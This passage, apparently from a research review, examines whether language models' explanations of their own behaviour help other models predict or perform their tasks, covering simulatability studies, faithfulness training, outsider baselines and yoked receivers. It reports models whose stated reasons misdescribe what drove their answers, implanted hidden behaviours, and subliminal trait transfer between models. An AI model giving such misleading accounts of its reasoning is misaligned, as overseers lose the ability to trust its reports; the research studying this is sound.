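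The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a simulator could judge, for example, that renaming the inputs would change whether the model makes the mistake. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. They left out claims where the change fell in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss, because each was an idea the investigator had thought worth testing.

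Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, why they had behaved as they did. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged claims with and without these explanations. The explanations did not improve the simulators' judgments for either model.

Another of their examples suggests how such an explanation can go wrong. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who believed the reasoning would have predicted that the order didn't matter.

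### Why do the results differ?

The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because Mayne and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and found that its explanations raised simulators' accuracy from 72.2 to 80.3 percent. Karvonen and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, which might have made its explanations worse. But the Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering either, and their explanations helped in Mayne and colleagues' tests.

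Simulator strength does not explain the difference from earlier studies well, because the weaker simulators gained nothing either. Stronger simulators are harder to help, and Claude Opus 4.8 is probably stronger than any simulator in the earlier studies. But Gemma-3-12B got no benefit from the explanations of surprising behaviour, even though the larger Gemma-3-27B gained 11 points in Mayne and colleagues' study.

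A more promising reason is how much information the simulator has without the explanation. For a patient with suspected heart disease, it gets only the model's yes or no answer. For the code, it gets the model's whole response, which correctly works through each step before misstating the range and may already contain much of what an explanation could add. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged claims about Qwen3-8B from the conversation alone, it had about an 81 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen true claim above a false one. Karvonen and colleagues could test this by hiding everything in the response except the behaviour to be explained. If the explanations then helped, the full response must have made them redundant.

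A simulator may also know enough about the task to do without the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September, examined this with models that sort texts into categories. They chose test texts so that the model being predicted was right on exactly half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50 percent. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 70 percent when they had seen only the names of the categories and the text, with no explanations and no examples of the model's behaviour. Even if such a simulator matched every one of the model's correct answers, it must also have matched a share $e$ of its errors, where

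$$0.5 + 0.5\,e = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 0.4$$

The simulators matched at least 40 percent of the model's mistakes without any information about the model, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both. Adding explanations changed few predictions. The gains were clearest on a hard task, distinguishing similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge helped them less. Telling the simulators to imitate the model generally lowered their scores.

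Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that simulators could no longer rely on what they already knew about the categories. A deliberately empty explanation, which only revealed which category each label stood for, beat every real method of its type that they tested. The results show that a gain may be small because the simulator had little need of the explanation, or large because the explanation gives away the labels. They don't show that simulators ignore what chatbots say about themselves, because these were explanations of simple text classifiers, produced by other methods.

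The choice of new cases also affects how much an explanation helps. Mayne and colleagues' cases are short lists of features, of which at most two change, so an explanation that covers the main features has a good chance of mentioning the ones that changed. When Mayne and colleagues let more features change, the normalised gain fell. In a long conversation there may be hundreds of things to edit, and an explanation that correctly names one cause may not help with a claim about another.

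How much explanations help a simulator predict a model's answers depends partly on which follow-up questions researchers choose, even when the explanations stay the same. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, follow-ups that replaced a key term with a related one were usually best at revealing a gain with the weaker simulator. With the stronger simulator, follow-ups that swapped words like "some" and "all" were among the best.

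Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the task, since they studied odd behaviour and mistakes while Mayne and colleagues studied ordinary classification. Mayne and colleagues found some evidence that gains are smaller on other material when they tested two models on brief stories about social stereotypes, in which the model might have to say whether a professor or a truck driver was incompetent. Qwen3-32B's normalised gain was 9.4 percent, compared with 35.6 percent in the main study, and Gemma 3 27B's was 2.9 percent, compared with 34.9 percent. But they also created the new cases differently, so the subject may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

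Selecting surprising behaviour could matter even more than the length of the conversation. A model that describes what usually drives its answers will often be right about an ordinary case, but it is much more likely to be wrong if an investigator picks out only the cases where it did something strange. Running the same procedure on unremarkable responses to the same prompts would show how much the selection matters. The most plausible reading for now is that models can usefully explain their routine decisions, especially to a reader who has seen little else, but not their stranger mistakes.

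The most capable models might do better. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as a simulator but did not ask it to explain its own behaviour.

### Can training make explanations more useful?

If a simulator can automatically score a model's explanations, researchers can use the scores to train the model. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* with the reasoning that models write before they answer. Their main experiments used gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-A22B on two-choice questions about logic, ethics, law and general knowledge.

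In one version, the researchers added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The simulator read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state that the cue had influenced it, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if it led the simulator to the right prediction. They then trained the model to write more like the successful examples and less like the unsuccessful ones. In the other version, another model wrote new questions without cues, for example by changing the subject of the original question or turning "most" into "least".

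With cues, the score rose by about 35 points. Without them, it rose by only about 2. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Hase and Potts scored the cue test by combining two rates:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{cue influences detected} \times (1 - \text{false alarms})}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a simulator detects 25 percent of the cases in which a cue changed the answer and raises false alarms in 5 percent of the others. The score is √(0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49. If training raises these rates to 75 and 10 percent, the score becomes √(0.75 × 0.90) ≈ 0.82. A model scores higher if its explanations show when a cue changed the answer, but not if they cite the cue every time. For the questions without cues, the researchers used plain accuracy.

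Even so, the contrast is large enough to matter. When there is a cue, the model has to learn to report one kind of influence, which the researchers know in advance. On other new questions, useful reasoning could concern almost anything. Hase and Potts also made the second test harder by choosing questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not do well by relying on its own knowledge.

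Training with cues that favoured an answer also did not make the models better at reporting cues that argued against one. They seem to have learned to acknowledge a certain kind of persuasion rather than to report influences in general. The training did not aim to make them less easily influenced, so a trained model may still follow the professor's opinion but be more open about doing so. That openness would help someone who checks its reasoning for undue influence.

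Karvonen and colleagues tried broader training, teaching Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to write the explanations that the investigator had reached through its experiments. They used about 22,000 examples for the smaller model and 34,000 for the larger. The trained explanations of new behaviour helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, so a test with only weak simulators would have suggested that the training worked. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and many of these were wrong. Advice that is only sometimes right can still improve a weak simulator's poor predictions, but a strong simulator becomes less accurate if it follows that advice over its own better judgement.

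After training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, cited a user's stated opinion as the reason for its answer about equally often whether or not the opinion had affected the answer. It did so in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had made a difference and 82 percent of cases where it had not, up from 1 percent in both before training. The larger model learned to distinguish the two kinds of case to some extent, citing the opinion in 61 percent of the first and 31 percent of the second.

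Training worked better when the models did not have to come up with the cause themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained other copies of the two models to answer only yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both copies improved substantially on behaviour they had not seen in training, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when predicting from the conversation alone. People who learned artificial grammars similarly did better when answering questions about which letters could come next than when describing the rules unprompted. But asking a model about a particular edit requires already suspecting a cause, while a good explanation could reveal one that nobody had thought of.

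## Does a report say anything an outsider could not have guessed?

A report can beat a no-report baseline without containing anything that only the reporter could know. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains that his age and chest pain raise the risk. A simulator that reads this may predict the model's other answers better. But a nurse who had never seen the model could have written the same explanation from what she knows about heart disease.

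A stricter test compares the report with one written by an outsider who has the same evidence about the reporter's behaviour but no access to the process behind it. Privileged information is what the reporter can say about itself that the outsider could not. Psychologists made a version of this comparison with people in the 1970s.

### People's reasons and observers' guesses

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their own responses with the same theories anyone else would apply to them. In one experiment, 152 students read a selection from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the whole selection, and others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Removing either description changed the average rating of emotional impact by less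 than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86 percent of the students who had read the crib description said it had increased the impact.

The students who had not read a description can serve as outsiders. When the researchers showed them the missing text and asked what effect it would have had, their predictions were very close to the mistaken reports of the students who had read it. Going through the experience gave people no visible advantage in describing its effect.

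The crib might have raised some readers' ratings and lowered others', so an average effect of zero doesn't prove that every student was wrong. But if the 86 percent had been right, and the crib had raised their ratings by half a point, the ratings of the remaining 14 percent would have had to drop by about three points to cancel that out, so many of the reports were probably mistaken.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more systematic test, also published in 1977. Participants read a file about a woman who had applied for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated how likeable, intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and said how much each detail had affected each rating. This produced 20 reported influences, which the researchers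 could check by comparing the ratings of people who had read different versions. Observers who had not read the file estimated the same 20 influences.

The participants' reports closely matched the observers' estimates. Both were fairly accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that a good academic record counts, and mostly inaccurate about the other three qualities. Nisbett and Wilson concluded from results like these that we need not assume people consult what the psychologist Daryl Bem had called "a fount of privileged knowledge".

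### Does matching an observer prove a lack of access?

A participant and an observer can give the same answer for different reasons. The participant may have noticed that the applicant's grades impressed her, while the observer only guessed that grades would matter. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) made a related objection, that the test is confounded if similar answers are treated as evidence that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. Agreement on a wrong answer is stronger evidence against access, because direct access should have kept the participant from making the observer's mistake.

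However, the question may have asked for something participants could not observe. Each read only one version of the file. A participant could have noticed a flash of sympathy when she read about the spilled coffee, but not how she would have rated the applicant without that detail. To answer, she had to imagine another version of the file, much as the observers did.

The comparison also relied on group averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less. The average influence would be zero, matching the guess of an observer who thought nobody would care about coffee, yet each participant might still know how it had affected her own rating. Critics who reanalysed the study with different statistical tests concluded that it contained clear evidence of access. A better design would have each person rate dozens of files, so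 that researchers could measure how much each detail affects that person's ratings and check whether her report fits them better than an observer's guess does.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their own experiments. Participants may have reported an influence because the experimenter seemed to expect one, or denied one to avoid looking foolish. The questions also came seconds or minutes after the response. To show that people could never report such influences, researchers would have to interrupt them mid-judgment, after coaching them to pay attention to their thoughts. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) cites theories suggesting that people may report causes accurately when they process information "mindfully".

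### Explanations swapped between models

Mayne and colleagues asked whether any plausible explanation would have helped their simulators as much as a model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The table shows the normalised gain (the percentage of errors removed), averaged over the three best models in each family.

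| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better than the replacements in every family, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. The differences are small but statistically reliable. The replacements still delivered between 88 and 95 percent of the gain, so self-knowledge does not explain most of the benefit. If a capable model and another model agree that a patient has heart disease, the capable model's reasons are generally nearly as useful for predicting the other model as that model's own reasons.

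Part of the advantage could arise because a model can see its own written reasoning when it explains itself, while other models can't. But the Gemma models, which write no such reasoning, also had an advantage. When Mayne and colleagues turned off reasoning in GPT-5.2 and replaced its explanations with Claude Sonnet 4.5's, the difference was 8.9 points, with a wide margin of error (4.5 to 13.2). The advantage also varied by subject, from 4.6 points on breast cancer to 0.9 on moral dilemmas.

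One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time there, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models then made different predictions about a similar employee who had more education and had been in the job longer. All five simulators predicted GPT-5.2's second answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from Claude's.

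Mayne and colleagues took the results as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But Claude had been asked to explain only its own prediction, not GPT-5.2's. If it had first seen GPT-5.2 judge a few dozen employees, it might have noticed how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time in the job. The experiment shows that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model, but leaves open whether an outsider could have found it out.

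### Four reports about the same decisions

Adding an outsider to the earlier comparison of swapped reports distinguishes between these possibilities. In this invented example, a simulator predicts a model's loan decisions on 100 new applicants four times, each time with no memory of its other attempts.

| Report given to the simulator | Correct predictions |
|---|---:|
| None | 60 |
| Another reporter's: a second model explains how it makes such decisions itself | 70 |
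| An outsider's: an analyst who has studied 500 of the first model's decisions describes its habits | 75 |
| Its own: the first model explains how it decides | 79 |

The model's own report raises the score by 19 points. The second model's report accounts for 10 of those points by stating that income and missed payments matter, which is true of most lenders. The analyst's report adds another 5 because she has noticed that this model penalizes a recent move unusually heavily. Only the last 4 points, the difference between 79 and 75, measure privileged information. Mayne and colleagues' comparison corresponds to the difference between 79 and 70, which also includes whatever an analyst could have learned by watching the model.

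If the ceiling is set at 95, to allow for decisions the model would not repeat, its report recovers 19 of the 35 points possible over no report, or 0.54. Compared with the analyst's report instead, it recovers 4 of a possible 20 points, or 0.2.

A difference of 4 in 100 is also weak evidence. Suppose the two reports led to different predictions for 16 applicants, and the correct prediction came from the model's own report for 10 of them and from the analyst's for 6. If the reports were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 45 percent of the time. Privileged information is likely to be a small part of what a report conveys, so testing for it takes far more cases than testing whether the report helps at all.

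A difference of zero would not prove that the model lacked privileged information, since the model might have left that information out of its report or the analyst might be a better writer. Giving the model and the analyst the same format and word limit would reduce the effect of writing skill.

### A model that predicted itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the outsider the same kind of evidence as the reporter. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second letter of its response would be if it were asked to complete a given sentence. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the more capable model.

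The result also held in the other direction. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent accuracy. Greater general ability therefore can't explain both advantages. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed how GPT-4o answered by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of predictions about itself. On questions where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

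Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may run through the response internally and then read off the second letter. GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, so the result would count as privileged information. But it is information about *what* the model will say, and a model could have it without knowing why it will say it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection, which in their strict sense requires a model to represent its own internal states and not merely use them.

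The advantage was also limited to short, simple answers. When models had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting when a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would sway it. Its predictions were right 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5 percent of the time. Predicting this would be much more useful to someone deciding how far to trust a model than knowing the second letter of its answer.

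### Later tests disagree

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did find that a model predicted its own answers better than another model could when the questions contained hints. They added remarks such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. After training, Qwen's predictions were completely correct 83.4 percent of the time and Llama's 58.1 percent. Without training, Qwen's were completely correct only 8.9 percent of the time.

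Karvonen and colleagues used nearly the same pair of models but found that neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same claims. The claims covered far more kinds of influence than hints alone. The researchers suggest that the advantage of self-prediction may be fragile, or that a varied set of behaviours needs more training data. If the second explanation is right, both models must learn the target's general habits before the target can benefit from its inside view.

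Other apparent cases of self-knowledge have failed when researchers compared the model's report with an outsider's guess. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, described a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, and considered this a minimal example of introspection. But a high temperature tends to produce odd sentences, which any reader can notice. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposed having other models judge the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

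In two earlier studies, models had learned to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' internal activity, which seemed to require looking inward. Singh and colleagues trained much simpler outsiders to predict the same labels. These were basic classifiers that received only the words of the input, or just two names from it, and they generally did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues made the labels in one of the studies arbitrary, so that they no longer corresponded to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

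Some evidence is positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though how well they use it varies across models and tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the research as mixed, which seems fair because positive results have come mostly from narrow tasks, and some disappeared when researchers chose a better outsider for comparison.

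### Could a closer or better-informed outsider catch up?

Even a clear advantage over an outsider may only reflect the choice of outsider. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. Since every model resembles itself most, it should predict itself best even without any special ability to look inward. Binder and colleagues' two-way comparison of GPT-4o and Llama doesn't rule this out, because each model resembles itself more than the other.

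Li and colleagues' results fit this argument. In another of their tasks, they trained models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features, or patterns of activity, inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions an average score of 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 77.0 for Llama-3-8B, the earlier version of the target. Whatever gave Llama-3.1-8B its advantage over Qwen was apparently also available to a closely related model. Researchers could test several outsiders, from distant models to near-copies, and see whether the model predicts itself better than similarity alone would explain.

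Similarity between the reporter and the outsider can also hide privileged information. If two models share a habit, the outsider can describe its own habit and be right about the other model. Their reports would then not differ, even if the reporter had introspected. The same could have happened in Nisbett and Bellows's study, where participants and observers may have reacted similarly to the coffee.

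The other worry is that the outsider has seen too few decisions. In the loan example, the model might have reported that it ignores missed payments from more than five years ago. If only three of the 500 decisions involved such payments, the analyst could easily have missed the pattern, but she might have found it in 5,000. Those points would reflect how much data she had, so it would be a mistake to call them privileged.

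Binder and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour. Its accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, compared with 48.5 percent for Llama. Li and colleagues found that the amount of data matters a great deal at first. With 0.8 percent of the training data, Llama had reached between 71 and 89 percent of its final scores on the feature task, while Qwen had reached between 24 and 66 percent. A comparison at that stage would have exaggerated Llama's advantage, though some of that advantage remained after full training.

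Mayne and colleagues gave their replacement explainers none of the target model's other answers. Letting the explainers study a few hundred of those answers before writing would show how much of the two-to-four-point advantage depends on the explainer being the target model.

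## Can one model's words make another model perform the task?

A yoked partner has to do the task, while a simulator only has to predict the reporter's answers. To use a language model as the partner, researchers give it another model's words and measure how much better it performs.

An early version of this test fell between the two. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a "student" model to copy a "teacher" model's answers. The student saw the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test. The researchers compare this to someone who studies a graduate school's past admissions decisions, along with the committee's reasons, and then predicts new decisions from the applications alone.

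Removing the explanations before the test prevents leakage. To check this, the researchers used explanations that only encoded the teacher's answer. The teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the explanation highlighted the first tenth of a review if the answer was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A student that saw these highlights at test time could have read off every answer. In one comparison, a student that saw them only in training matched the teacher on 82.8 percent of new reviews, compared with 91.5 percent for a student without explanations.

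The real explanations were also highlighted words, not sentences. The best method, highlighting the words the teacher weighted most, raised agreement by 1.4 to 2.6 points for students built much like the teacher. For a student with an older design, it raised agreement from 71.1 to 78.1 percent after 4,000 reviews. But highlighting random words raised it to 75.8 percent, so most of that gain had little to do with which words were highlighted.

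Explanations also helped less as the student saw more examples. When the task was answering questions about a passage, explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. When thirty online workers tried the film-review test, explanations did not clearly help them. Workers who studied random highlights predicted the teacher best, at 75 percent against 69 percent for the best explanation method, though the difference could easily be chance.

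### A larger model teaching a smaller one

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a student model perform a task using a teacher model's explanations. A small student answered yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. It got 58 percent right using its own explanations and 63 percent using a larger model's. With a much larger teacher and a different student, the gain was about 8 percentage points. Explanations written by people helped more than those written by a model. A large student's accuracy fell steadily as a smaller teacher explained more.

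In that experiment, the teacher explained the same questions that the student then answered, whereas a yoked partner has to apply instructions to new cases. Saha and colleagues came closer to this in another experiment, where the teacher explained two sample questions in each of five rounds and the student answered new questions unaided. The student's accuracy rose from 55 to 61.6 percent. Samples with answers but no explanations raised it to 59 percent, so more than half of the improvement came from seeing solved examples. When the student was given its own explanations instead, its accuracy fell with each round.

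The researchers also report that a teacher can reduce a student to chance by misleading it, but false explanations did not cause that fall. The teacher ranked the questions by how much it predicted its explanations would help, and started with those where it predicted the least help or the most harm. The student was at chance by the time the teacher had explained 60 percent of the questions. In a separate test, the teacher imitated explanations that contained false statements, and the student scored only 2 points lower than with ordinary explanations. If the teacher in the first test had explained every question, the order would not have mattered.

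Choosing questions well had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 63 percent when the teacher explained every question to 71 percent when it explained only the 40 percent where it expected to help most. But the teacher used the correct answers to choose the questions, so the 71 percent partly reflects information that was not in its explanations.

### One model's reasoning in another model's prompt

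Researchers can also put one model's reasoning where another model would normally write its own. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) did this with five models and 100 medical problems. Each problem gave a patient's notes and asked for a clinical value. Another model first removed any sentence that stated the answer from the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems each receiving model got right with reasoning from different sources.

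| Receiver | No reasoning | Its own | GPT-OSS-20B's | Nemotron-1.5B's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 10 | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18 | 24 | 44 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45 | 43 | 43 | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 36 | 38 | 40 | 30 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38 | 41 | 44 | 34 |

With 100 problems, differences of a few points mean little, but some of these are large. OpenThinker did as well with GPT-OSS's reasoning as GPT-OSS did itself. If the baseline is the receiver's score with its own reasoning and the ceiling is GPT-OSS's own score, OpenThinker's recovered share is about 1.05 and Nemotron's is

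$$\frac{26-14}{43-14} \approx 0.41$$

Nemotron scored 39 when the researchers left the answers in, so much of its benefit had come from the answers. Even without them, the text may include every step of a patient's calculation except the last sum, which would help with that patient but not necessarily with the next one. Nemotron's reasoning also lowered the score of a stronger receiver, GPT-OSS, from 45 to 24.

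Pal and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models agree. They measured consistency, which is how often two models give the same answer when they have the same reasoning text, averaged over pairs of models. On the medical problems, consistency rose from 25 to 66 percent. In a second set of tasks, models had to state the rule that links five inputs to their outputs. Agreement on these tasks, scored by how similar the stated rules were, rose from 54 to 62 percent when the shared text combined sentences from several models.

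Receivers also converged on wrong answers. On the medical problems, no shared text raised the five models' average accuracy above 41 percent, so two models can both have been right on at most 41 percent of problems, on average. If they agreed on 66 percent, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 25 percent of problems, which is more than a third of all agreements.

Agreement can even rise without a gain in accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical problems and gave the same five receivers its reasoning from before and after training. The receivers' agreement rose from 11 to 39 percent, but their accuracy went from 30 to 29 percent.

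### Putting a trained skill into words

In all of these tests the receiver could already attempt the task, but the yoked design needs a reporter that has learned something the receiver has not. One approach shows a model a few examples in its prompt, asks it to write an instruction, and scores the instruction by how well a model carries it out on new inputs. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes this method but instead compares a model's report with the intended concept, part by part. This comparison can pinpoint what is missing but gives no credit for a different rule that also works. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found that models that stated the rules of text games better also tended to play more efficiently (a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people), but this doesn't show whether their words would help another player.

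A skill learned from examples in the prompt is also a weak parallel to weeks of practice, since the examples are still available to the model when it writes. A skill that came from training is a closer parallel, and some work on such skills uses soft prompts. A language model turns each piece of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. To make a soft prompt, researchers skip the words and use training to find numbers that make the model do a task well, without changing the model itself. These numbers work like an instruction, but nobody can read them.

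Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to translate soft prompts into English. One soft prompt was trained to sort sentences into five categories: drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar. Its translation listed all five but added harp, cello and banjo. Across a wider range of tasks, the translations kept an average of 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance when used as ordinary prompts.

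The 32 percent figure ignores what the model could do without instructions, so it is not a recovered share. The soft prompts averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 32 percent of that is about 0.23. If the model scored 0.10 with no instructions (an invented number), the recovered share with the soft prompts as the ceiling would be (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.72 − 0.10) ≈ 0.21. The translator was also a separate model that had not learned the tasks itself, so some of the loss may come from its misreading.

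In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple trained soft prompts to find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs and medical scans, using ten labelled images for each field. The model with the soft prompt described the objects in those images, then condensed its descriptions into one instruction. The original model, without the soft prompt, used that instruction on new images.

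The instruction scored 12.5 out of 100, matching the best automated prompt search. Handwritten instructions scored 11.3, and the soft prompts that the descriptions came from scored 14.7. If those two scores are the baseline and the ceiling, the instruction recovered roughly (12.5 − 11.3) / (14.7 − 11.3) ≈ 0.35 of the gap between them. The scores come from single runs of a method whose results vary by 20 percent or more between runs, so this share could be far off.

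A model might also write a good instruction just from looking at the training images, without having learned anything from them, so the researchers repeated the procedure without the soft prompt. Only the difference between the two instructions measures how much of the trained skill the model put into words.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned in training, but not reliably unless researchers also train them to report it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built an add-on for this purpose that detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, while the earlier adapters missed some and consistently reported wrong ones instead. A yoked version would give each description to a fresh copy of the original model and measure how often the copy then behaved like the trained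 model. The description "It sometimes gives false answers" might count as a detection, but it does not specify when the copy should give them.

### Would the receiver have managed alone?

A capable receiver may succeed with a poor report because it can do the task anyway. Before its extra training, the DeepSeek model in Pal and colleagues' study got 11 percent of the medical problems right, yet receivers that read its reasoning averaged 30 percent. They averaged 29 percent with no reasoning to read, so the text added almost nothing, though it would have seemed very helpful if their scores had been compared only with the DeepSeek model's.

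One solution is to test the receiver on items that it fails alone, but the experimenter has to choose them carefully. Suppose a receiver can answer 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, getting about 70 right in total. The experimenter keeps the 30 it missed and tries them again with a useless report. The receiver guesses again and gets about 15 right, so the report seems to have raised its score from zero to 50 percent. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by running the 30 questions a second time without the report and using that score as the baseline. Trying each question several times before choosing would also remove most of the lucky and unlucky guesses.

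The questions the receiver got right on its own are worth keeping as a separate set, because a bad report can lower its accuracy only on those questions. Testing GPT-OSS only on problems it failed alone could not have shown how much Nemotron's reasoning hurt it.

With ordinary tasks, such as finding aeroplanes in photographs, a short instruction may work mainly by prompting a skill the receiver already has. Invented tasks provide a cleaner test because the receiver can't know the rules beforehand. For example, researchers could train one model on an artificial grammar and give the instructions it writes to another model that has never seen the grammar.

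### Does the receiver respond to what the text means?

Two models from the same family, built from the same original model or by the same developer, may also share something that the words don't express. Alex Cloud and colleagues found an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then have it write number sequences. They remove anything that refers to owls and train a student on the rest. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the instruction.

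The student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference, even though a person reading the numbers would find nothing about owls. Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often become stronger too, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model.

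These students were *trained* on the teacher's text, so the result is a direct warning about tests like Pruthi and colleagues', where the student also learns by training. It is less clear that a receiver that only reads a report in its prompt would be affected. But related models can share more than language through prompts too. The soft prompts for finding objects contain no words, yet they slightly improved a newer model from the same family (by 0.8 points out of 100).

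Three of Pal and colleagues' five models have "Qwen" in their names, so some of the agreement among them could reflect shared habits. Using a receiver from another family helps check this. GPT-OSS comes from a different developer, and its reasoning gave OpenThinker the largest gain in the table. Saha and colleagues also found that explanations helped when teacher and student came from different families. Similarity within a family therefore can't explain all of the benefit, though models from different developers may still have learned similar habits from similar text.

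The other check is to have a third model paraphrase the report. If the receiver does as well as before, it was probably using the report's meaning. A drop in performance is harder to interpret because the paraphrase may have lost something useful, as seems to have happened when Hong and Roth had a model reword the text that had most influenced an answer. A paraphraser that knows the task might also correct a mistake or fill a gap, so the best choice is an unrelated model that has seen only the report.

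Researchers can also change a report's meaning and leave nearly everything else the same. For example, they can change "pick the string with the *most* vowels" to "pick the string with the *fewest* vowels". A receiver that follows the report should then pick different strings. If it keeps picking the same ones, it must be relying on something else, perhaps its own assumptions about the task.

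## Can an explanation predict well and still misdescribe the process?

A receiver who follows a report exactly may predict the reporter's behaviour well even if the report is false. Suppose a bank's lending model decides every application by postcode, but the explanation it gives is income. If the model favours the postcodes where most people have high incomes, anyone who believes the explanation will predict most of its decisions correctly.

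### Usefulness and fidelity

Predictive usefulness is the gain in correct predictions that a report brings. Let $f(x)$ be the reporter's answer to an input $x$, $h_r(x)$ what a receiver predicts after reading the report, and $h_0(x)$ what he predicts without it. Over a set of test inputs,

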